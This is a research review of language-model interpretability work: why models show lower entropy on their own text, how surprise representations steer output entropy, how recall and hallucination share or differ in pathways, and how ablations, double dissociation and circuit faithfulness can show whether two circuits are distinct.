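One experiment isolated the effect of authorship by having Llama read answers to 20 questions from itself and four other instruction-tuned models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Llama's entropy, measured at each token, was lowest on its own answers (text a model generated itself is called on-policy, and any other text is off-policy). This held whether the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without a template, but the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The assistant role and the model's own authorship therefore each lower entropy.

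The researchers had each of the five models read the answers from all five to check whether Llama's were simply easier to predict. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, which can't happen merely because one model writes more predictably.

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap when it read the same answers, and the template made only a modest difference. But none of those answers came from the base model itself, so this result alone doesn't show that a base model's entropy is the same on its own text as on other text. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 did read its own output, and its entropy was about the same as on text from other models.

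Most of the difference in entropy between chat and web text (0.02 versus 1.74 nats) probably comes from the format, the role and the kind of text, rather than from who wrote it. In models of about 70 billion parameters, average entropy was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own answers than on those of other models.

### Persona, size and training stage

The researchers also tested whether the effect depends on the default assistant persona. They told all five models to write as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. In a separate test, Llama wrote under eight personas and then read each set of answers under all eight. Entropy was lower when the reading and writing personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. This pattern was much weaker in the base model.

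This is relevant to creative writing because people often ask for a persona to get a different style. A new persona raises the model's entropy a little, but not back to the base model's level.

The advantage for a model's own text grew with model size, from essentially none at about 2 billion parameters to its largest at about 70 billion. Each size class included only two or three models, and some of the differences between them could come from their training. Still, a researcher looking for this effect in a very small model would probably miss it.

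The table shows how OLMo-3's entropy on its own text compared with its average entropy on other models' text at each stage of post-training.

| Stage | Assistant's turn | User's turn | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

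Supervised fine-tuning ties the effect to the assistant's turn, DPO extends it to other formats, and reinforcement learning strengthens it, mostly outside the assistant's turn. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising because the first two stages train the model on text that it didn't generate during training. They suggest that training on assistant turns makes the model more confident there, so its replies contain fewer surprising tokens. If unsurprising text itself lowers entropy, those replies would then make the model even more confident.

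### How surprise changes entropy

The cascade requires a mechanism that turns unsurprising input into confident output, and even the base model seems to have one. The researchers had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue 20 web texts at several temperatures, and measured entropy before the sampler applied the temperature. As the text grew longer, entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, drifted down at lower temperatures, and drifted up at a high temperature.

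They next measured the effect of a single token. They fixed a context, recorded the entropy H of the model's next-token distribution, and then appended a token with surprise S. The entropy of the following distribution is H′. They repeated this with tokens from 20 different ranks, from the most likely to much less likely ones. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + b

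The left side is the relative change in entropy. The first term on the right measures how far the token's surprise exceeded its average, which is H for tokens drawn at temperature 1. The number a is the sensitivity to this excess surprise, and b is the relative change after a token whose surprise is exactly average.

The sensitivity a was similar for the post-trained model with chat prompts, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. But b was strongly negative with chat formatting and close to zero on web text for both models. The table illustrates this with invented values, with H at 1 nat and a at 0.2.

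| Surprise of the added token (nats) | New entropy if b = 0 | New entropy if b = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

When b is zero, entropy falls only after a token that is less surprising than expected. When b is negative, entropy also falls after a token that is about as surprising as expected, though a very surprising token can still raise it.

This relation explains the drift in the base model. A low temperature makes the sampler choose likely tokens, so S is below H on average and entropy falls step by step. A high temperature has the opposite effect, which probably explains why Parupudi and colleagues found such wide raw distributions in text sampled at temperature 1.5. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling, which removes the most surprising tokens, so the same process may also contribute to the decline they saw in the branching factor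 of long answers.

The contrast in b may not come from chat formatting as a whole. The researchers measured chat prompts where the reply begins, but web text in the middle of passages, so the strongly negative b could be specific to the opening of a reply, where Yang and colleagues saw a steep decline in branching. Measuring b at many positions within replies would separate the two explanations.

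### Steering surprise and steering entropy

Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted tokens into bins by their surprise and averaged the activations in each bin at layer 21 of 80. The averages formed an ordered curve from low to high surprise, so the activations represent how surprising the latest token was. Sorting by the entropy of the next-token prediction gave a similar curve.

They then steered the activations towards different points on each curve. Moving towards high surprise raised the output's entropy, and moving towards low surprise lowered it, by roughly as much as the differences between the bins. Steering across the whole range of the entropy representation, from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text.

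The representation of surprise influences what the model does next, while the representation of entropy looks like a by-product. Probes alone would have found both, so a researcher who used only probes might have mistaken entropy for the quantity that controls the model's behavior.

However, the researchers steered surprise in layers 0 to 39 and entropy only in layers 4 to 20, though they steered entropy more strongly. An entropy representation in later layers might still affect the output. The surprise result is firmer because steering surprise worked, and that finding doesn't depend on ruling out other layers. But it covers only ten contexts at each level of starting entropy.

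Surprise also can't explain low entropy at the start of a reply, before the model has produced any text. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily during reinforcement learning. That token's distribution depends only on the prompt, so post-training must also lower entropy in some way that doesn't involve surprise.

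### Choosing a topic before the reply begins

A post-trained model may settle on a topic while it is still processing the request. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this with eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", each paired with a prompt that names the topic, such as haggis. Across 50 replies per open prompt at temperature 1, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct concentrated on fewer topics than the base model for all eight open prompts.

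Even if the model's answers cover a narrow range of topics, several foods could remain possible until the word that names one. To test whether the model commits earlier, the researchers started its reply with words such as "Haggis is" and let it continue. These words came from the model's own answer to the haggis prompt, so they were natural after that prompt but would often conflict with whatever food the model would have chosen after the open prompt.

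The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open prompt than after the haggis prompt, and this held in all eight subjects. In the base model, the difference was reversed. The base model probably had many topics available after the open prompt, so the inserted words narrowed its options. In the post-trained model, they seem to have disrupted a choice it had already made. This evidence of early commitment is only suggestive, because each condition had ten sampled replies and the two prompts also differ in wording. It is somewhat like the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme in advance.

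The model could also report such an interruption. The researchers told Llama that someone might have written the start of its reply and asked whether this had happened. Attention heads read stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens. In five subjects where Llama reliably detected short insertions, the researchers replaced the vectors for the user's open prompt with those for the prompt that names the topic. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict then fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects, and to 0.16 in the fifth.

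The replacement worked even when made after the reply was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens and compares it with the reply when it has to judge. But the new vectors came from a prompt that names haggis, so the model may have compared the reply with the question it now appeared to have received, which requires no stored intention.

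The model's verdict on whether it wrote something seems to use a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy. The researchers split the effect of the replacement into a part along the entropy and surprise representations and a part at right angles to them. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect. The verdict is therefore poor evidence about what controls the model's entropy.

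### Different directions for own and foreign text

The result that comes closest to showing separate internal modes concerns the directions the network uses to represent quantities such as surprise and entropy. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read web text, these directions resembled those of the base model, with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.74 at layer 21 for seven of the eight quantities tracked. When it processed its own chat replies, the directions were nearly at right angles to the base model's.

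The chat format could have caused the change, so the researchers kept the format and the model the same but replaced the assistant's turns with replies from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for Llama's own replies and for the replacements were still nearly at right angles, so authorship, or something closely related to it, seems to matter more than format. Style and quality remain possible explanations, because a 3-billion-parameter model writes differently from one with 70 billion. Replies from another model of Llama's size would make a better control.

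The two sets of directions are nearly perpendicular, but they could still come from the same circuit. Many neurons contribute to every direction in the residual stream, and the same neurons could produce both sets in different proportions. The study doesn't include an ablation that disrupts the processing of a model's own text but leaves text from other sources unaffected, or the reverse.

### What remains unexplained

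Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the model distinguishes its own text from other text. It could use features of style, traits of its usual persona, or a comparison with a stored plan, and they suspect it uses a mixture. They also don't know how the representation of surprise comes to change the output's entropy, or why training on text from other sources is enough to produce the effect.

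Entropy neurons are a plausible last step between surprising input and higher output entropy. Surprising input might make them more active, which would lengthen the residual stream vector, increase the divisor in the final normalization, and flatten the output distribution. Nobody has yet connected the work on surprise with the work on entropy neurons, but a researcher could use Stolfo and colleagues' method to steer the surprise representation while holding that divisor fixed. If entropy stopped responding, the effect would depend on the rescaling. Otherwise, the surprise signal would have to change the logits by another route.

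The May 2026 study used simple conversations and models well behind the frontier. The researchers don't know how the effect behaves in agentic work, where a model's own text alternates with web pages, files and tool output. Nearly all of their 20 main questions call for explanations, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. None asks for a story or a poem, so the study doesn't show whether the same mechanism keeps entropy low when an assistant writes fiction.

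## Whether inventing and recalling use the same pathways

A model can recall when the basketball player LeBron James was born if it learned the date in training. It may also invent an equally plausible date when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. If recall and invention were separate modes, different parts of the network should produce the two dates.

### How a model recalls a fact

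The usual account of recall comes from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) summarise it as three steps in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* An example prompt is "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

1. In the early layers, the network enriches the subject. It adds information about Obama to the residual stream at the tokens of his name.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads move this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model will make its prediction.
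3. In the upper layers, the network reads out the attribute that the prompt calls for, so that "Honolulu" gets a high logit.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar circuit in two Gemma 2 models. Early attention heads gathered the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads moved attributes from there to the end of the prompt. To find this circuit, the researchers ran a prompt about an unknown song, replaced the activations at one point in the network with those from a prompt about a known song, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right answer.

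This explains correct answers, but not what happens when the first step finds nothing to add.

### A gate for unfamiliar names

Before answering, the network may detect whether it has stored facts about a name. To look for such a check, Ferrando and colleagues gave the models questions about films, songs, cities and basketball players. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for SAE features that were active on one group of names but not the other across all four types.

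The features that best separated real names from altered ones were in the middle layers. One was active on the real names *12 Angry Men*, "Yellow Submarine" and Michael Jordan, and another was active on the altered names "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan".

To find out whether the model uses these features, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Without any changes, it refused to answer some of them. When they increased the unknown-name feature, it refused nearly all. In a separate example, the same change made it refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model stopped refusing and described Wilson Brown as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

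These steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so a second test is more convincing. When the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. The model therefore relies on this direction when it declines to answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features came from SAEs trained on the base model, but they controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training tied refusal to a signal the base model already had. This fits the view that post-training mostly selects among the base model's existing abilities.

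The signal also affects recall directly. The heads that extract attributes normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Increasing the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for known names, and increasing the known-name feature raised it.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a similar mechanism, in which a "can't answer" circuit is active by default unless features for familiar names suppress it. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often occur when this suppression goes wrong. That could happen when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact the user wants.

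### What the gate leaves open

A gate can determine whether a model answers without determining which components produce the answer. The invented date of birth for Wilson Brown may have come through the same attention heads that would have retrieved a real one. This is plausible because the known-name feature makes those heads attend more to the name, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't trace where the invented date came from.

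Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found that invention is easier to suppress than recall. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about real and made-up entities in eight categories, such as celebrities, proteins and medical conditions, and recorded its activations just before each reply. A classifier trained on the celebrity questions could tell real from made-up entities in the other seven categories with 91.5% to 99% accuracy, but one trained on the medical questions did little or no better than chance in other categories.

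The activations seem to reflect more than whether a name is familiar. A classifier performed at about chance on the original questions when it was trained on questions that need no knowledge of the entity, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is.

They then built a steering vector from the celebrity questions. When they asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist, the unsteered model listed headaches and numbness, while the steered model replied that there was no such disorder. Moderate steering reduced these inventions but had little effect on answers about real entities. Only extreme steering made the model fail to recognise real entities.

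Ardoin and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that the network encodes the two behaviours differently, but a single threshold for refusal could also explain it. If famous names are far above the threshold and made-up diseases are only just above it, a moderate push will make the model refuse only the questions about diseases. The researchers also say that their direction may combine a feature for unfamiliar topics with a feature for creativity. They didn't separate the two, so the experiment can't show whether inventing a disease's symptoms draws on anything the model uses for stories.

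### False answers that follow the recall route

Cheang and colleagues argue that many false answers come from ordinary recall. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training data, so a model may say that he was born there. The association is real, but it isn't about his birthplace. Other errors have little to do with the person in question. For an obscure name like Brenda Johnston, the model might just give a plausible city, such as Portland.

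The researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. The table shows their main results for LLaMA.

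| Measure | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Length of the subject's activation vector, layers 10–15 (correct answers = 1) | 1 | About 1 | About 0.95 |
| Average cosine similarity of last-token activations within the group, layer 25 | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | About 0.5 |
| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
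| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The researchers also disrupted each step of recall in turn, layer by layer. The layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated hallucinations, while the same disruptions had much less effect on unassociated ones. Both correct answers and associated hallucinations had low entropy, which may help explain why models sometimes give false answers with high confidence.

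Part of the similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated hallucinations as errors that depend heavily on attention to the subject, so these errors were bound to resemble recall at the second step. They acknowledge this and rely on the tests at the subject and the last token as independent evidence. But those tests aren't fully independent, because information about the subject reaches the answer mainly through attention. The comparison is also uneven, because they split the errors by dependence on the subject but kept all the correct answers together, including any lucky guesses.

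Attempts to detect the errors give a clearer idea of how similar the two kinds of answer are. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe on LLaMA's last-token activations scored 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations but only 0.69 for associated ones. Using the answer's probability as the detector gave 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. The probe's 0.69 is too low to be useful for detection, but it suggests that associated hallucinations and correct answers differ slightly inside the network.

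Ferrando and colleagues found a comparable signal in a small Gemma chat model. One feature, which is also active in news reports about unknown causes and undisclosed conditions, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. They didn't divide the errors into associated and unassociated ones, so the feature may mostly detect the easier kind.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had produced associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The model apparently couldn't distinguish the last two groups. When it was trained on associated hallucinations instead, its refusal rate for questions that had produced them rose to only 33%.

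These results are compatible with a gate that opens when the subject is familiar. Obama's name would open it whether the model goes on to say "Honolulu" or "Chicago", and the same recall process could then produce either answer.

Unassociated hallucinations are closer to pure invention, and Cheang and colleagues conclude that a different internal process generates them. However, their evidence also fits a weaker signal along the same pathway. If almost no information about Brenda Johnston reaches the last token, a city name is still likely to follow "was born in the city of", and the upper layers may supply a common one. The last-token activations fit this explanation because they vary less among unassociated hallucinations, as they would if the prompt's wording determined most of the answer. A stronger test would remove the recall heads and check whether the model could still invent answers,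 though other components might retrieve the same facts.

### Stored facts against statements in the prompt

Fiction often requires a model to accept a premise that contradicts what it learned in training. If a story says that Australia's official language is Indonesian, later sentences should agree with the story. Several studies have examined this conflict using prompts much like those in the test of entropy neurons, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is".

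Ortu and colleagues identified attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that favour a stored fact over a false statement in the prompt. When they increased these heads' attention to the false word, the models gave the true answer more often. They named these factual recall heads and suggested that the heads suppress the copying of false statements. McDougall and colleagues had studied one of the same GPT-2 heads and concluded that it suppresses copying in general.

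*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments to decide between these explanations. With no intervention, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts. This rose to 5,274 when α was 10 but fell to 70 when α was 100, because the model then usually gave neither answer. Changing randomly chosen heads by moderate amounts did not produce a similar increase.

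The heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. When the researchers replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, strengthening the heads made the models less accurate. GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% when α was 5 and below 70% when it was 10. Pythia's share also fell below 70% when α was 10, and its wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also".

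The subject's name also contained the answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. With α at 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, so some of what looked like recall was probably copying from the subject's name. Pythia, which is much larger, seemed to recall more. When the subject's name didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads raised Pythia's share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

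When the false statement and the question had different sentence structures, GPT-2 gave the true answer on up to 2,186 prompts without any intervention. A matching structure seems to encourage copying, regardless of the content.

The heads also specialise somewhat by subject. One head in Pythia promotes the false word when the answer is a place and the stored fact when the answer is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is almost zero, so earlier studies could easily have missed it. This specialisation is by topic, not by whether a text is factual or creative.

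These results weaken the case that a "factual" set of heads opposes a "creative" set. The heads that resist a false premise also resist a true one, so they don't distinguish a story from an encyclopedia article. However, the experiments don't cover fiction itself. Filling in one missing word after a "redefine" instruction is very different from keeping a story consistent with its invented world for several pages.

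### Creativity and hallucination by layer

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) compared creativity and hallucination by taking answers from different layers of the same network. It used early exit, which produces text from an intermediate layer and skips the later ones. Four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters answered trivia and search questions 50 times at each layer.

The researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. They measured creativity by sorting the correct answers into groups with similar meanings and counting the groups. For the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, "Nothing happens" and "The seeds pass through your digestive system" would count as two creative answers, but "You will grow a watermelon in your stomach" would be a hallucination. They then calculated a combined score for each layer:

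balance = 0.5 × creativity + 0.5 × (1 − hallucination)

He and colleagues report a trade-off between creativity and hallucination. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both, and larger models scored higher on both. The layer with the best balance was often an early one, such as layer 8 of 32 in Llama 2-7B and layer 4 of 40 in Llama 2-13B, but in Llama 3-8B it was layer 30 of 32.

The trade-off is not good evidence of a shared mechanism. More varied sampling usually produces both more kinds of correct answer and more errors, so the sampler alone could explain the effect of temperature. The best layer also depends on the decision to weight the two scores equally.

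The definition of creativity is an even bigger limitation. A model that writes a story about a boy with a watermelon in his stomach would get no credit for creativity, because the story's claims are false. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether fiction and hallucination share components. He et al. call their definition narrow and limit their conclusions to questions with objective answers.

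### Does reducing hallucination reduce creativity?

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (December 2025) found that methods for reducing false statements don't all reduce creativity. The researchers tested Chain of Verification (self-checking), DoLa (comparing layers) and retrieval on programming problems, but only the first two on stories. They measured the share of techniques in each program that did not appear in a set of human solutions, and how rarely each story repeated short word sequences. The table shows the change from each model's normal score, with ranges covering different numbers of constraints in the prompt.

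| Method | New techniques in programs | Variety of wording in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | About +5% to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B; about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | −2.5% to −1% for Llama 1B; −1% to −0.5% for Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen-Coder 7B; mostly below zero for Mistral 7B, with one rise to +3% | Down to about −8% for Llama 1B; −3% to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral 7B |
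| Retrieval | Between about −5% and +3%, depending on the model | Not tested |

None of the methods had much effect on whether the programs worked and met the constraints, or on the quality of the stories.

Most of these effects are small. A 1% change in the share of new techniques could easily be noise, and the results are averages of only three runs. The study also doesn't report how much each method reduced hallucination on these tasks, so we can't tell how much creativity is lost for a given gain in accuracy. Retrieval may have had little effect because the documents were coding tutorials, which often didn't match the problems.

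DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's logits from the final layer's. The researchers suggest this reduces creativity because creative possibilities may be more prominent in early layers. To test this, they trained probes to predict whether a program would use new techniques. The probes worked better on early layers than on late ones. The researchers then gave more weight to the predictions of the five layers most strongly linked to creativity and less to those of the five most weakly linked. In Llama and Qwen-Coder models, this increased the number of new techniques without making the programs less likely to work.

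This seems to support an early-layer source of creativity, but there are other explanations. The probes read the model's activations after it had seen about 40% of a solution, so they may have detected techniques already in the text. Early layers also usually make less certain predictions, so adding them to the final ones may just flatten the distribution, as a higher temperature would. Comparing the method with ordinary sampling at the same entropy would help settle this. The probes were also specific to each model, since those trained on Llama's programs didn't improve Qwen-Coder's.

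### Falsehoods that are not errors

A novelist who invents a character's birthplace hasn't made a mistake, and some definitions of hallucination account for this. *HAD* (2025), which describes models for detecting hallucinations, defines fabrication as unverifiable content with no basis in real-world knowledge, but excludes creative fiction. The sentence "He was born in San Francisco" could be fabrication or fiction, depending on what the user asked for.

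A language model might represent this difference, or it might produce the same words in the same way, with the context coming only from the user. Liu and colleagues tried to link narrative components to hallucination, but their mixed results don't settle the question.

Models can recognise famous fiction. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how much probability a model gave to the word "real" rather than "fictional" after a name. The average was 0.994 for real entities and 0.002 for well-known fictional ones. But a model that identifies a famous character is recalling its training data, as it does when it recites *Alice in Wonderland*. It may not keep track of the fact that a character it has just made up is fictional.

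*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes one set of statements that draws on existing fiction, including words from the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi, which a model may have seen in training. Another set uses made-up entities that a model can't have seen. The study classes both sets as neither true nor false, so they could help researchers distinguish recognising fiction from inventing it.

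Work on role-play is more relevant to what a model represents while pretending. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that giving a model a persona moves its internal representations of truth partway towards what the persona would say. This suggests that the model neither simply treats the persona's claims as true nor keeps its own view entirely separate.

The shift can be much larger over a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), some information that a model represented as factual at the start was represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge stayed about the same. The paper suggests that the model may be playing a role cued by the conversation. Steering along the same direction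 could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A truth direction found with factual questions may therefore not mean the same thing in the middle of a story.

None of these studies compares deliberate fiction with mistaken assertion of the same content in one model. The role-play study seems to come closest, but a persona may sincerely hold false beliefs, whereas a storyteller knows the story is invented.

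A direct comparison could use one prompt that asks where Wilson Brown was born and another that asks for the opening of a story about him. The researchers would start both replies with "Wilson Brown was born in the city of" and record the model's activations at the last word. His name is equally unfamiliar in both prompts, so the unknown-name feature should be active in both. If the story prompt prevented a refusal without increasing the known-name feature, fiction would avoid refusal through a different mechanism from the one for known names. The researchers could then disable the heads that extract attributes and see whether this changed the choice of city for both prompts or only for the factual question.

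## What it takes to show that two circuits are distinct

Suppose researchers disabled the heads that extract attributes, and Wilson Brown's birthplace changed in the factual answer but not in the story. Each of the three views could explain this. On the components view, the story got its city from another part of the network. On the steering view, the story prompt had already made those heads less active, so disabling them made little difference. On the sampler view, the changed city could be a different random draw, though the researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities before sampling.

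The components and steering readings are hard to tell apart partly because "distinct circuits" can mean at least three things:

- Stories and explanations use different heads, neurons or features.
- They use the same components but connect them differently. A head that keeps track of a character might feed one MLP in a story and another in an explanation.
- They use the same components and connections, but at different levels of activity.

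Removing a whole attention head tests whether the two styles use different components, but it also cuts all of the head's connections. To test the connections individually, a researcher has to subtract the head's output from the input of only one later component at a time. To test activity levels, the researcher can run an explanation prompt with the shared components scaled to their average activity in stories, and see whether the model writes a story.

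Any two large sets of components will share some by chance, so the number they share has to be compared with the number expected by chance. If a model has N heads, random sets of sizes a and b share ab/N of them on average. Two random sets of 100 heads out of 1,024 would have about ten in common. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble either Broca's aphasia, in which people speak haltingly, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which they speak fluently but make little sense. Over 13 pairs, the Broca's and Wernicke's sets shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. Very different behaviours can therefore depend on many of the same heads.

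### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another. Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that one such patient is weak evidence for separate systems. Someone who can read common words but not rare ones may have a single damaged reading system that fails on rare words because they are harder. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient, injured in a different place, with the opposite impairment. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

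In a language model, two ablations of the same network replace the two patients. Removing set A should worsen stories but not explanations, and removing set B should do the reverse. The scores in this table are invented, with the intact model set at 100.

| Components removed | Stories | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 50 | 95 |
| Set B | 94 | 55 |
| Random set of equal size | 97 | 97 |

Liu and colleagues' narrative ablations supply only the row for set A.

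A difference in difficulty can imitate a double dissociation. Suppose that one circuit produces both styles, and that removing A damages it slightly while removing B damages it severely. Stories get steadily worse as the damage increases. Explanations hold up under light damage and then collapse. The scores, again invented, might be:

| Components removed | Stories | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Set A (light damage) | 70 | 95 |
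| Set B (heavy damage) | 25 | 5 |

Without A, the model is better at explanations than at stories, and without B, it is better at stories than at explanations. But removing B did more harm to both styles, so there is no reason to assume two circuits. Davies describes a stricter test by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Stories must score higher without B than without A, and explanations must score higher without A than without B. The first table meets both conditions, since stories score 94 without B and 50 without A, while explanations score 95 without A and 55 without B. The second table fails the condition for stories, which score 25 without B and 70 without A.

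Passing this test doesn't prove that the circuits are separate. Davies describes a system with two modules that both tasks use. If one task depends more on the first module and the other on the second, partial damage to each module can produce a double dissociation. Stories and explanations could both use heads that track characters and heads that retrieve facts, but in different proportions. Removing increasing shares of each set would help, because completely removing a module that both styles need should harm both.

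Artificial neural networks have provided other counterexamples. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995), damage to a network that read words aloud produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, disputes some of these claims but accepts that a network without modules can show a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Networks learn an item better if it is common or follows the same pattern as many others, and both properties protect it from damage. Stories and explanations may also differ in how common they are in the training data and how regular their wording is, so a researcher would need to control for both.

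Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found them in a network with a single mechanism and argued that they were just the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who tries enough sets of components will find some that seem to affect only stories. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the sets on one group of prompts, testing them on another, and comparing the results with those from many random sets.

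Davies replies to such results that a double dissociation can make one explanation more probable than another, as evidence does in any other science, but does not prove it. This evidence could be stronger in language models than in people, because researchers can damage the same model in thousands of ways, whereas neuropsychologists depend on the injuries patients happen to have.

### One circuit that combines two mechanisms

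Researchers usually look for a circuit by scoring how much each connection affects the model's answers, averaging the scores over many examples and keeping the connections with the highest averages. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

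The score is the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this procedure on examples that don't all use the same mechanism. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, a task in which a model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when each circuit had 5% of the model's connections.

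| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task's examples, but the mixed circuit worked on both. The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the other two, with 28% of its connections in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. If the researchers had treated the two tasks as a single "factual answering" task, they would have found a faithful circuit and might have concluded that there was a single mechanism.

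A single task can also involve more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones or adding a third person. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others, covering 136 pairs in three models. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

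The circuits that failed on each other's variants still had many connections in common. Their median overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit, was 0.45. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 62% of their connections. The median was only a little higher, at 0.54, for circuits that worked on each other's variants. Overlap alone is therefore not a reliable test of whether two mechanisms are distinct.

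Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by their connection scores before looking for circuits. This separated examples of different tasks, and it mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, the circuits from these groups weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

A model could easily use several mechanisms across a collection of stories too, such as one for dialogue and one for description. But the method would be harder to apply to stories, because faithfulness depends on the score of a right answer, and a story has no right next word. Comparing the logits of "Once" and "Teachers" would test only how the model starts its response.

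### Many circuits for one task

The opposite problem is that one task can yield several different circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed this in GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end in "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. Both circuits gave the right name every time, although they shared only 96 of 2,351 connections (4.1%). On eight other benchmarks, two such circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

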